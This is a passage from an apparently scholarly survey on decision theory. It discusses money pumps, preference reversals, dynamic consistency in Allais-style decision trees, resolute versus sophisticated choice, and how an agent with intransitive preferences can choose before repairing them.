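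A policy of refusal would not be a repair even if it always worked, because she would still have the three preferences and still violate the standard she accepts. Turning C down often enough might lead her to prefer A to C, but then the change in preference would be the repair, not the refusal. Gustafsson makes the related point that if people have to give up their original preferences to avoid exploitation, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

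### Which preference does the pump count against?

Reversing any one of her preferences stops the dean's original pump, but at a different point.

| She reverses | New ranking | Contract she ends up with | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C | A | $0 |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B | C | $1 |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A | B | $2 |

Reversing C ≻ A is cheapest only because she happened to start with A. If she had started with B, she would have paid nothing by reversing A ≻ B. The fees in the last two rows aren't wasted either, since they buy her the contract that is best by her new ranking. So the three repairs are still tied after considering the pump.

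An interview by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how this can feel to the person concerned. Their experiments concerned what psychologists call preference reversal, which differs from Elga and Gustafsson's use of the term: a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. A male student had considered these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His three prices |
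|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 chance of 1,600 points | 25/36 chance of losing 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 chance of 400 points | 1/36 chance of losing 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

He had chosen Bet B all three times. When Sarah Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict, he said he had "no qualms" about it. She then talked him through a pump. He agreed to pay 550 points for Bet A, to exchange it for Bet B, and to sell Bet B for 401 points. He ended up with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this.

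Unlike the plain statement of the conflict, the pump got him to say that he might change something, but he didn't know what. He first considered lowering his price for Bet A, but when Lichtenstein told him it would have to be 399 at most, he said the bet was worth more to him than that. He then considered choosing Bet A, but admitted that he would still be happier playing Bet B. The interview ended without him changing any of his answers.

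A calculation might have helped him more than the pump did. Bet A pays about 385 points on average and Bet B about 386, so if he cared only about average winnings, 550 was far too much for Bet A. His price for Bet B was also too high, since that bet could pay at most 400 points. These facts are reasons to doubt his prices but not his choice, and he could have discovered them without losing any points.

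One student's interview can't show how people usually respond, and in experiments on larger groups the setting seems to matter. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported that preference reversals became less common when the tasks were simpler or more like a market. In some auctions with immediate feedback, people reversed in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. When people priced the bets individually instead, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different in the fifth.

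When preference reversals do fade, it is hard to tell whether people have repaired their preferences or only learned what to bid. The student could have protected his points by announcing a price of 399 for Bet A, but he told Lichtenstein he would have been doing it "just to make myself look rational".

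## Can the agent keep the preference and still be dynamically consistent?

Someone who shares Savage's first preferences, for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, has no cycle for a dean to exploit. His trouble starts when he has to make one of those choices in stages. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, calls him Rory and turns Allais's second pair of gambles into a tree, so that part of the draw happens before he chooses. With Savage's prizes, the tree looks like this:

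```
Draw --- tickets 12-100 ---> nothing
  |
tickets 1-11
  |
Choice --- safe ---> $500,000
  |
risky
  |
  +--- 10 chances in 11 ---> $2,500,000
  +---  1 chance in 11  ---> nothing
```

If Rory plans to choose the safe option, he has an 11% chance of $500,000, which is Gamble 3. If he plans to choose the risky one, his chance of $2,500,000 is 11/100 × 10/11 = 10/100, which is Gamble 4. He prefers Gamble 4, so before the draw he plans to choose the risky option. But if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, he prefers $500,000 for certain and takes it. He is dynamically inconsistent because, when he has to choose, he no longer prefers the option he preferred before the draw.

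That story assumes that Rory prefers a sure $500,000 to the risky lottery L, which his preferences among the four gambles don't tell us. But he would still depart from his plan if he preferred L. We can change the tree so that tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000. The safe plan then amounts to Gamble 1 and the risky plan to Gamble 2, so he plans to take the sure $500,000 but chooses L on arrival. If he is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option should give him a strict preference. So he will depart from his plan in one of the trees, as long as he ranks the two options on arrival just as he would if somebody offered them to him outside the tree. Much of the dispute is about whether he has to rank them the same way in both situations.

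### Three ways through the tree

In the first tree, suppose that before the draw somebody offers to hold Rory to the risky option for $1,000. (If $1,000 is too much, a smaller fee will do.) What he does depends on how he deals with his future choices.

| | Pays the $1,000? | At the choice | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no | takes the safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
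| Sophisticated | yes | cannot choose | −$1,000 | $2,499,000 | −$1,000 |
| Resolute | no | takes the risky option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

A naive chooser acts on whatever he prefers at the time. Before the draw Rory plans to gamble, so he sees no point in paying anyone to make him do it, but when the time comes he takes the sure money. He ends up with Gamble 3, the one he liked less. This is not a sure loss, but a trader could arrange one. Suppose Rory owns Gamble 3. He pays $1,000 to exchange it for Gamble 4, and if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he pays another $1,000 to exchange the risky lottery for a sure $500,000. Whichever ticket comes up, he gets what Gamble 3 would have paid, minus $1,000 or $2,000.

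A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to predict what he will do and plan around it. Rory knows that he would take the safe option, so if he wants Gamble 4 he has to pay for it. This leaves him $1,000 worse off on every ticket than if he had kept his money and gambled anyway. Thoma points out that what Rory gives up need not be money, and that he would also pay not to hear whether one of tickets 1 to 11 had come up, since without that news he could choose Gamble 4.

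Sometimes a sophisticated chooser has nobody to pay and must give up the best plan. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, recalls an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A potential addict would most like to drink for a while and then stop. She knows that once she starts she won't stop, so she never drinks.

A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out. Rory declines the offer, reaches the choice and gambles. He gets Gamble 4 without paying for it, but he has to turn down half a million dollars that he would rather have at that moment. He then has a one-in-eleven chance of winning nothing.

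The philosopher David Gauthier thinks a resolute person acts against his preference when he carries out his plan, while Machina and McClennen, discussed below, think he changes his preference to fit the plan. Dynamic consistency concerns what a person prefers, so if Rory still prefers the sure sum when he gambles, his conduct matches his plan but he is not dynamically consistent. He is consistent only if he has come to prefer the gamble by the time he reaches it.

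### From consistent choice to independence

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates an argument he first published in 1988, that anyone who chooses consistently in every tree must satisfy independence. The main steps need four premises:

1. The agent has a way of choosing in every finite tree, including whatever remains of a tree once she is partway through it.
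2. What she chooses depends only on the consequences she could end up with, and not on how the tree arranges the choices and chances.
3. At a later choice, she chooses as she would if the remaining part of the tree were the whole of it.
4. She treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

Suppose a tree gives the agent C with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets her choose between A and B, where A, B and C are any lotteries and p is any probability greater than 0. By premise 3, if she reaches the choice between A and B, she chooses as she would if she faced that choice alone. By premise 4, planning to choose A amounts to the lottery pA + (1 − p)C, and planning to choose B amounts to pB + (1 − p)C. By premise 2, she must choose the same way if she is offered those two lotteries in a single choice. So A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB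 + (1 − p)C, which is independence.

Hammond excludes zero-probability branches because if p were 0, both plans would amount to C, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any A and any B.

He also derives the sure-thing principle, completeness and transitivity. Completeness comes cheaply, because he defines preference by choice, and a person who has to choose will choose something. (Etchart-Vincent's version assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity from the start.)

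In his recent work, Hammond presents all this as a theory of regret and contrasts it with Gilboa's. On Gilboa's test, a person could come to regret having followed an axiom. Hammond considers only regrettable *consequences* that result from a mistake the person could have foreseen, so drawing ticket 1 after a sensible gamble does not count. He finds such a consequence in Savage's story of the car radio, because the buyer pays more for the radio than he would have paid for it by itself. Savage's "error" therefore costs the buyer money, but only if that lower valuation is the right one.

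People who want to keep Allais's preferences have to reject at least one premise. Premise 4 has attracted the least attention. Someone who rejects it can say that the tree and Gamble 4 are different things, even though their overall chances are the same. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often do treat them differently and that rejecting Premise 4 avoids dynamic inconsistency, but doing so makes the value of anything in a tree awkward to calculate.

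Thoma objects that no single account of what Rory is trying to achieve supports both premise 2 and premise 3. Suppose that he ought to do well by his preferences among the options still open to him. Then he should take the $500,000 on arrival, as premise 3 implies, and he can't be criticized for having once preferred a plan he can no longer choose from the start. Suppose instead that he ought to do well by the preferences he still has among the plans that were open at the outset. Then he should gamble, as premise 2 implies, and premise 3 is wrong. If both sets of preferences count, he has a reason to look for a compromise between them, but not obviously a reason to change either.

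This seems right but incomplete. Someone who already accepts independence will find both premises natural, but Rory needs a reason to accept them together. The argument from the $1,000 fee is better because Rory ends up with less money than he could have had whichever ticket comes up, and this doesn't depend on which of his preferences among gambles we use to judge him.

### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina rejects premise 3. He thinks that people with preferences like Rory's have no reason to ignore the part of the tree they have come through, since the value they put on one branch depended on the other branches from the start. A risk that Rory ran without harm may still affect what he wants after it has passed.

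Machina's best-known example, which Etchart-Vincent retells, concerns a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either of them. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then asks for another toss. If premise 3 is true, his request is reasonable, because his mother is again choosing between giving the gift to Abigail and tossing a coin, and she prefers the toss. She replies that he has had his chance.

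Nobody would call her inconsistent, and she needs no strength of will to refuse. Similarly, Rory might say that choosing just after surviving an 89% chance of getting nothing differs from being offered $500,000 without having faced that risk. If he still wants to gamble for that reason, he is dynamically consistent, and nobody can charge him a fee for binding himself in advance.

But much of the example's appeal comes from fairness. Benjamin's mother cares that he had a chance, so we could count that as part of the outcome, as we did earlier with regret. "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "Abigail gets the gift because I said so", and independence may survive. (Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, return to the whole debate with preferences for fairness in mind.) It is harder to say why the 89 losing tickets should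 matter to Rory. Some people do care about the past when they choose. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, some students let a safe investment they had turned down affect a later choice, and still did so after reviewing their answers. But those students were responding to an option they had refused, not to a risk they had run.

Machina's reply therefore works for people whose preferences still depend on what might have happened when they reach the later choice. If Rory finds that he just wants the $500,000, the reply doesn't apply to him.

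### Keeping to the plan anyway

Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice is meant for people who do feel tempted to abandon their plan. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes McClennen's idea that someone choosing over time can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

We can treat Rory before the draw and Rory at the choice as partners. If they don't cooperate, the earlier Rory pays $1,000 to bind the later one, who then faces the risky lottery $1,000 poorer. If the earlier Rory can trust the later one to gamble, he keeps the money, and both are better off. This arrangement meets McClennen's requirement that both selves can expect to gain from being resolute.

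The difficulty is that the later Rory chooses last, when the $1,000 is safe whatever he does and he would rather have the $500,000. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes, isolates this problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, and you needn't drink it to keep the money. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars. But you know that by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

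Rory is in a better position than you are in the toxin case, where you have no reason to drink once the money is in the bank. His risky option gives him a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and he only has to overcome a preference for something safer, but he still needs a way to do that. Etchart-Vincent cites the psychologist George Ainslie's suggestion that people keep resolutions by making private rules, which hold because each lapse would set a precedent for the next. That plausibly explains how people stick to diets, but it helps Rory less, since he will probably face a choice like this only once, unless he thinks of it as one of many risky decisions to which the same rule applies. The few experiments that Etchart-Vincent reviews are not encouraging either, since people mostly chose as if the past didn't matter and departed from their plans.

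Jaffray thinks cooperation should be easier within one person than between strangers, because parts of the same mind can't bluff one another. But he doubts that the self at a later choice must care about what would have happened elsewhere in the decision tree. He therefore proposes a procedure that requires less of that self. The agent first discards every plan that does worse than some other plan whatever happens. Each later self can then veto any plan that would leave it worse off, by more than a fixed amount, than the best it could do from that point on.

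In Rory's case, the first step rules out paying the $1,000. If his later self will tolerate gambling, he gets Gamble 4. If not, his later self vetoes it and he is left with Gamble 3 for free. He then avoids the certain loss without acting against his preference at the time of choice, but his earlier self does badly, because before the draw he preferred paying for Gamble 4 to getting Gamble 3 for free. So a person can avoid the loss without following his whole original plan, but he has to give up either what he wanted before the draw or what he wants after it.

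Resolute choice would also protect people with Ellsberg's preferences from Elga and Gustafsson's money pump. A resolute agent pays nothing to send the seller away. But after the announcement, she has to refuse his offer to swap her ticket for a dollar and another ticket she likes at least as much.

### Giving up the ordering instead

Rory could instead keep independence and drop ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. In 1988 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that, in decision trees, dropping independence while keeping ordering causes trouble that dropping ordering does not.

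The trouble he had in mind appears when we replace an option with another that the agent likes equally well. It was not the $1,000. According to Thoma, he held that gambling without paying is not available to a sophisticated Rory, because Rory knows that he won't do it. If so, Rory never passes up anything better that he could have had.

Suppose that on arrival Rory is indifferent between the risky lottery and a sure $450,000, and we replace the lottery in the tree with $450,000. Before the draw, he valued the risky plan more than an 11% chance of $500,000, but the plan that replaces it gives him only an 11% chance of $450,000. The replacement therefore makes the whole tree worse for him at the start, even though it makes no difference to him once he reaches the choice. This never happens to an agent who satisfies independence.

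Someone who gives up completeness can avoid it too. Suppose a woman can't decide how much better $2,500,000 would be than $500,000, and allows that it might have anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15 times the utility. We saw that the preference for Gamble 1 requires a ratio below 1.1 and the preference for Gamble 4 a ratio above it, so she has no ranking of Gambles 1 and 2, and none of Gambles 3 and 4. She can pick Gamble 1 on one occasion and Gamble 4 on another without breaking any rule, because neither choice expresses a preference. Nobody can exchange her risky lottery for an equally good sum of money either, because no sum is equally good at every ratio she allows.

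This is attractive for a person who hesitates over Allais's gambles, but Savage reported two definite preferences. Gaps in a ranking also cause trouble in sequences of choices, as with the candidate who has no ranking of Contracts A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Broome's example of Abraham, who can't rank obeying God against saving his son Isaac. He sets out for the mountain to sacrifice Isaac, which is permissible, and turns back at the foot of it, which is also permissible. But he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have done better to stay at home. Seidenfeld identified a real difference between the two ways of weakening the theory, but both can lead to bad outcomes in sequences of choices.

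### Was the better plan available?

Buchak keeps the ordering and weakens independence, so she needs a different reply. In her exchange with the philosopher Rachael Briggs, the agent is Rhoda, who follows Buchak's theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose Rhoda has the same utilities as before: 0 for nothing, 1 for $500,000 and 2 for $2,500,000. The risky lottery is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, and the sure $500,000 is worth 1. Unlike Rory, she would therefore gamble once she reached the choice. This conflicts with her preference in advance for the certain $500,000 in Allais's first pair.

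Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that such preferences can lead Rhoda to adopt a plan when another does better in every possible state of the world. Suppose that before choosing between Gambles 1 and 2, she can learn whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, and that she gets a small bonus for agreeing to learn it, which adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome.

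| What Rhoda does | What she gets | Its value to her in advance |
|---|---|---|
| refuses the news and plays safe | Gamble 1 | 1 |
| accepts the news and then gambles | Gamble 2 and the bonus | 0.9951 |
| accepts the news and then plays safe | Gamble 1 and the bonus | 1.005 |

If she is sophisticated, she knows that after hearing good news she would gamble. She compares the first two rows and refuses both the news and the bonus. But on every ticket, the third row gives her the same as the first row plus the bonus.

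In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies, as Seidenfeld does, that the third row is not an option for Rhoda. Paying full price for a baseball ticket is foolish if you have a coupon but sensible if you don't. Rhoda can decide now whether to hear the news, but not what she will do afterward, so there is no time at which she could choose the third row. Briggs answers that a plan can be available without being available at any one time. Rhoda could take the first step, and she could take the second when she came to it.

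Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves, each of which makes its own decisions and can influence the others only as it might influence other people. Sophisticated choice suits this view, but then no self can choose the third row. On the other view, the agent is the person who lasts through time. She can choose the third row, and she has no reason to treat her later choice as a fact to plan around, so she should be resolute and get the bonus. Buchak concludes that only naive choosers end up with a plan worse than another they could have had, and she agrees that they are irrational.

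She imagines two people in Rhoda's place, one choosing before the news and one after. Both would prefer the third row to what they get. Most theorists would call them unlucky, not irrational, because each does the best she can given what the other will do.

I don't think either the comparison with two people or Thoma's reply to Seidenfeld settles the question, though Thoma's reply has more force. She observes that only Rory's own future choice, and nothing outside him, stops him from gambling without paying. The same is true of Rhoda. Her two selves also have the same utilities and attitude to risk and differ only in what they know, so we would expect them to coordinate, as Gustafsson argued about the candidate. Buchak allows that if a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack, resolute choice may be the best option for her theory.

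Briggs also objects that Rhoda can't evaluate the parts of a gamble separately and then combine them, because for her the value of one part depends on what the rest pays. She may have to consider the whole decision tree even for an ordinary decision. Being resolute doesn't make this objection any easier to answer.

### Who needs steady preferences?

Thoma agrees that the sophisticated Rory acts irrationally when he pays the $1,000, but she denies that he must adopt preferences that satisfy independence to avoid paying. He could also act against his preference when he chooses, or change it temporarily.

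To rule these out, we would need a reason why he should always follow his preferences among gambles, or keep them the same. Thoma thinks that what he ultimately wants, such as money, doesn't provide one. Suppose all you want is muffins, and you can keep 40 or toss a coin for 100. Wanting muffins doesn't settle which to choose, and either choice seems reasonable. It is then hard to see what is wrong with leaning one way today and the other tomorrow, provided you don't accept a sure loss of muffins.

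Thoma concludes that the theory's core requirements, including transitivity as well as independence, bind only people who want their choice dispositions to be stable across time and circumstances. Switching preferences to get through a decision tree frustrates that desire, and such people could have avoided this by having preferences that never need switching. Thoma finds the desire neither strange nor uncommon, but rationality doesn't require anyone to have it. She also finds it ironic that critics of resolute choice consider it too demanding to stick to one plan through one problem, when the orthodox argument works only for people who want to be much steadier than that.

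Thoma argues that an agent who is resolute, and who includes everything relevant when he sets up a decision, will behave approximately as expected utility theory recommends. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Accepting the hundred seems sensible, since together they would bring in $5,000 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of a loss. But a resolute person who looks at his life as a whole will notice that he gets many chances to take bets roughly like this one. If he would plan to accept them all, he should accept the one in front of him. A cautious person who is resolute could then keep his unusual preferences, but he would have few occasions to act on them. He can avoid this by planning over shorter periods, but his choices will then depend heavily on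 where he draws the boundaries between them.

### What is left to repair

Suppose that Rory accepts independence, as Savage did, and has trained himself to be resolute. No one can make money by selling him a way to bind himself. But outside the decision tree he still has both of his original preferences about Allais's gambles, which together violate independence. Like the candidate's policy of refusing to trade, being resolute does not repair the conflict between his preferences and the principle he accepts.

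Machina's version of Rory is in the same position. His preference at the later choice agrees with his plan, so he keeps the preference and is still dynamically consistent in the full sense. He does this by letting the losing tickets affect what he wants, which the sure-thing principle forbids.

Whether this should bother him depends on why he accepted independence. If he accepted it only because he had heard that people who violate it are certain to lose money, he no longer has a reason to accept it once he finds that he can avoid the loss by keeping to his plans. He can then give it up without making excuses, because he would have the same grounds for doing so even if his own preferences had never been in question.

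But Savage accepted the principle because he thought tickets 12 to 100 could not matter when they paid the same either way. If that is Rory's reason too, resoluteness makes his position more awkward, because he keeps his $1,000 by acting on a consideration that is irrelevant by his own standard. When he chooses, he knows that none of those tickets came up, and he would rather have the $500,000. He turns it down to follow a plan he preferred only because those tickets might have come up and paid nothing.

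Thoma's condition also applies differently to Rory than to someone with no view about the axioms. If accepting independence includes intending to keep his preferences in line with it, he already wants something close to stable dispositions to choose. Savage evidently had this intention, since he used the theory to police his own decisions. Switching preferences while going through a decision tree would frustrate that intention even if he lost nothing by it. Someone who merely believes that independence is a requirement of rationality, and doesn't mind being changeable, can't get a reason to revise his preferences from Thoma's argument. He must look for one in whatever convinced him that the axiom was true.

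## How should the agent choose before the conflict is resolved?

The dean wants the candidate to sign contract A, B or C by five o'clock, and she still hasn't decided which of her three preferences to change. She doesn't have to settle that by five, but letting the deadline pass is also a choice, and she knows it would leave her with only D, a one-year teaching post that she ranks below the other three.

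She could follow any of four policies in the meantime:

- act on the preferences she has now;
- follow transitivity wherever its verdict is clear, and otherwise please herself;
- choose only an option that would come first after some acceptable repair;
- postpone the choice.

Suppose the acceptable repairs are the three that each reverse a single preference. The middle columns of the table show which contract ranks first after each repair.

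| On offer | She now prefers | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D | C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D | First on some repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | B | A | A, B |
| B, C | B | B | B | C | B, C |
| A, C | C | A | C | C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | no favourite | A | B | C | A, B, C |

### Acting on the preferences she has

If the dean offers only A and B, the candidate prefers A and can take it. If he offers all four contracts, her preferences rule out D but don't determine which of the other three to choose, because whichever contract she considers, she prefers another.

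Kim gives some support to acting on present preferences, at least for pairs. Nobody can have preferences that cohere across every decision they might face, Kim argues, because they would have to grasp complete descriptions of everything that could happen. We should therefore ask for coherence only within the decision at hand, among the considerations that the person has chosen to treat as relevant. On this view, her preferences about C don't matter while she is choosing between A and B. When all three are on offer, she can narrow the considerations instead. If her goal is to earn as much as possible she should sign C, and if it is to have the highest rank she should sign A. But then the choice of goal does all the work, and she cares about both. (Kim treats this as a minimal kind of rationality and thinks that people can be more or less rational beyond it.)

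Her present preference may also depend on how the dean asks. In an experiment that Kim describes, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. They also said what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the first job. Most students chose the higher salary but named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. If the candidate is like them, the contract she signs under this policy depends on how the dean words the question.

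### What the standard settles

Transitivity gives clear guidance when every acceptable repair leads to the same answer. All three repairs imply that the candidate should not choose D or pay for a contract she could keep for free. No pair among A, B and C is ranked the same way under all three. If she follows transitivity only where its guidance is clear, she will therefore sign A, B or C, but she needs some other way to choose among them.

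### Levi on choosing without a settled ranking

In his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, Levi denied that a rational agent must have a single ranking of her values. People often have to choose before they have balanced one value against another, and he thought that an act then only needs to be "admissible", not optimal. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) defines an option as *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of the evaluations that the agent still regards as permissible.

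If we treat the repaired rankings as the permissible evaluations, the candidate may sign A, B or C, but not D. When only A and B are on offer, she may sign B even though she now prefers A, because that preference is one of the three she is reconsidering and she can't rely on it to rule out B. Levi similarly recommends that two people who disagree fall back on what they have in common and, at least for the sake of argument, suspend judgement about the rest. The candidate would suspend all three preferences until she had finished the repair.

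Two of the three repairs put A above B, but an argument Levi adapted from Savage counts against treating this as odds of two to one in favour of A. If the agent gave each evaluation a probability, she could combine them into a weighted average. That average would be a single definite evaluation, so she would no longer be suspending judgement. Levi also holds that value judgements are neither true nor false, so they cannot have a probability of being true. The two-to-one count depends on which repairs are listed, since A comes above B in exactly half of the six possible rankings. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* instead treats a choice between conflicting values as a case of choosing when something is indeterminate.

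Levi's rule is stricter than following unanimous verdicts. In his example, George and Tony have to agree on what to do about the Iraq War. Suppose they rate the options like this:

| | George | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased withdrawal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cut and run | 0 | 1 |

Levi counts every weighted average of permissible evaluations as permissible too. If George's ratings have weight *w* and Tony's have weight 1 − *w*, staying the course scores *w*, cutting and running scores 1 − *w*, and phased withdrawal scores 0.4. At least one of the first two scores is always 0.5 or higher, so phased withdrawal never comes first and Levi forbids it. If both men rated it at 0.6, it would come first when the weights were equal, and Levi would permit it.

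Even at 0.4, phased withdrawal would be admissible in a choice between it and either of the others, because one of the two men prefers it. It is inadmissible only when both of the others are available. Amartya Sen and some other theorists would let George and Tony choose it even then, because no single alternative beats it on every evaluation. Levi finds that intolerably lax. His position seems right for a compromise that would disappoint both men, but to apply it they need to know how strongly they prefer one option to another, which the candidate's three rankings don't show.

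Levi's rule only just allows Savage's first answers to Allais, Gambles 1 and 4. Suppose Savage has to choose in both situations before a coin toss decides which one is real. One repair ranks the combination of Gambles 1 and 3 first, and the other ranks Gambles 2 and 4 first. Under expected utility theory, the gap between Gambles 1 and 2 equals the gap between Gambles 3 and 4, so his original combination is halfway between the best and the worst on either repair. It is admissible because on one of the weighted averages Savage is indifferent in both situations, so no other combination is better. If it cost him a cent more than the others, it would be inadmissible.

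When several options are admissible, Levi lets considerations of security break the tie, as *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) explains. This works for Ellsberg's urn. If the share of black balls could be anything from none to two thirds, betting on red and betting on black are both admissible, but red is the more secure bet because its chance can't fall below a third. Security doesn't help the candidate, because each of her three contracts ranks last under one repair. She would do better to ask which contract is easiest to leave if she later regrets it.

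### How permissible choices can add up to a loss

Suppose the candidate follows Levi's rule one choice at a time, and the dean again offers her exchanges at $1 each.

| Exchange | Repairs that favour it |
|---|---|
| A for C | B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B |
| C for B | A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B for A | A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B |

The rule permits her to make each exchange because at least one repair favours it, but no repair favours all three. If she makes all three, she ends up with A and $3 less, which is worse on every repair than the A she started with. So the rule still permits the original loop unless she takes account of the exchanges she has already made.

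She could do this by discarding any repair that conflicts with her earlier choices. Paying for C rules out A ≻ B ≻ C. Paying for B then leaves only B ≻ C ≻ A, so she refuses the last exchange and keeps B. She has lost $2 but has the contract that the remaining repair ranks first. But she has now completed a repair without thinking about the jobs. If she had started with B and accepted the dean's next two offers, she would have ended up with C ≻ A ≻ B instead.

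Alternatively, she could keep all three repairs open, remember only the options she has turned down, and never accept anything that every repair ranks below one of those options. She would still refuse the last exchange, because she turned down A when it was free, but she would not have committed to a ranking. This seems the better policy for one afternoon. However, it depends only on past options, so it doesn't stop her from paying in advance to avoid a later choice that she can't predict, as in Gustafsson's pump for unranked options.

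### Why half a repair may not help

It may seem that she should at least make a start on the repair before she signs. Suppose another university offers her Contract E, which she ranks below B and C but above A. She now has three loops: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, A ≻ B ≻ E ≻ A and the longer A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A. If she reverses C ≻ A, she breaks the first loop but creates another, A ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A, so she still has three. Reversing E ≻ A as well would give her A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E, which has none. She can therefore be halfway through a perfectly good repair and have no fewer loops than when she began. (If she had reversed A ≻ B instead, she would have removed all three loops at once.)

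Counting loops is a crude way to measure progress, because the dean needs only one loop and can take her round it repeatedly. There are better measures for degrees of belief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, consider a bookmaker who will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, and 0.6 for one that pays 1 if it doesn't. A gambler who sells him both tickets collects 1.2 and pays out 1, so the bookmaker is certain to lose 0.2. With tickets twice as large he would lose twice as much, though his opinions would be no less coherent. They therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is 0.2/2 = 0.1 if size is the sum of the stakes, and 0.2 if it is the largest stake. They discuss six such measures, so a rate means little unless we know which measure was used.

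Such a measure of incoherence is useful only if lowering it does some good. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel prove that certain ways of becoming less incoherent are guaranteed to make a person's degrees of belief more accurate. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent set. Other ways of reducing incoherence don't have this guarantee, and Konek shows in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that even a change that is guaranteed to improve accuracy can lead to worse decisions.

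Konek's example is Joshua, who believes to degree 0.2 that a coin will land heads and to degree 0.2 that it will land tails. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. As he moves towards them, the sum of his squared errors falls from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, and his rate of sure loss falls from 0.3 to zero. But Joshua knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. Suppose he has to choose between these bets and relies on his degree of belief in heads:

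| | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bet G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

When his degree of belief in heads is 0.2, he chooses G, which is the better option. Once it passes 1/3, he switches to F, so he chooses worse even though he is less incoherent. He should have kept his belief in heads at 0.2 and raised his belief in tails to 0.8. Staffel's advice to move toward the nearest coherent beliefs was meant for someone with no other information to guide them.

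### From beliefs to preferences

These results concern degrees of belief, but the candidate's problem is with preferences. Schervish and colleagues link the two by treating a preference for one option over another as accepting a bet that pays the difference between them. One of their examples is a statistician who always tests hypotheses at the 5% level. Preferring that test to a 10% test at one level of noise in the data, and to a 1% test at a higher level, amounts to buying a bet on the hypothesis at about 0.72 and selling the same bet at about 0.70. By one of their measures, the rate of incoherence is about 0.024.

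We can do the same for the candidate if we know how much she would pay for each exchange. Suppose she would pay up to $200 to exchange B for A, $100 to exchange C for B and $150 to exchange A for C. One trip round the loop could then cost her $450, an average of $150 per exchange. If her preference for C over A weakened until she would pay only $30 to exchange A for C, the average would fall to $110. The dean could then get less money from her, but her preferences would still violate transitivity.

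To extend De Bona and Staffel's result to preferences, we would also need a measure of distance between sets of preferences, and something that improves as she gets closer to a coherent set, as accuracy does for beliefs. A belief about a coin can be closer to or further from the truth, but there is no obvious equivalent for a preference between two contracts unless there is already a fact about which contract is better for her. Saving money is a poor substitute for accuracy, for the same reason as in Joshua's case. Suppose that, on reflection, each step up in rank is worth less than $500 to her, so her reasons support C ≻ B ≻ A. If she reverses only A ≻ B, she has B ≻ C ≻ A. Her preferences are then transitive and the dean can no longer pump her, but she will sign B when she has better reason to sign C.

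### Acting on preferences she expects to have

Suppose the candidate has arranged to talk on Friday to someone who has held both kinds of post, and she expects to prefer B to A afterward. The dean wants her to choose between A and B today.

Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that the choices, the chances and the preferences at each point are not enough to determine what a person in such a position should do. He gives two cases in which all of these are the same. In both, he prefers one option now and can either decide to stick to it or leave himself open to an even chance that his preference will reverse.

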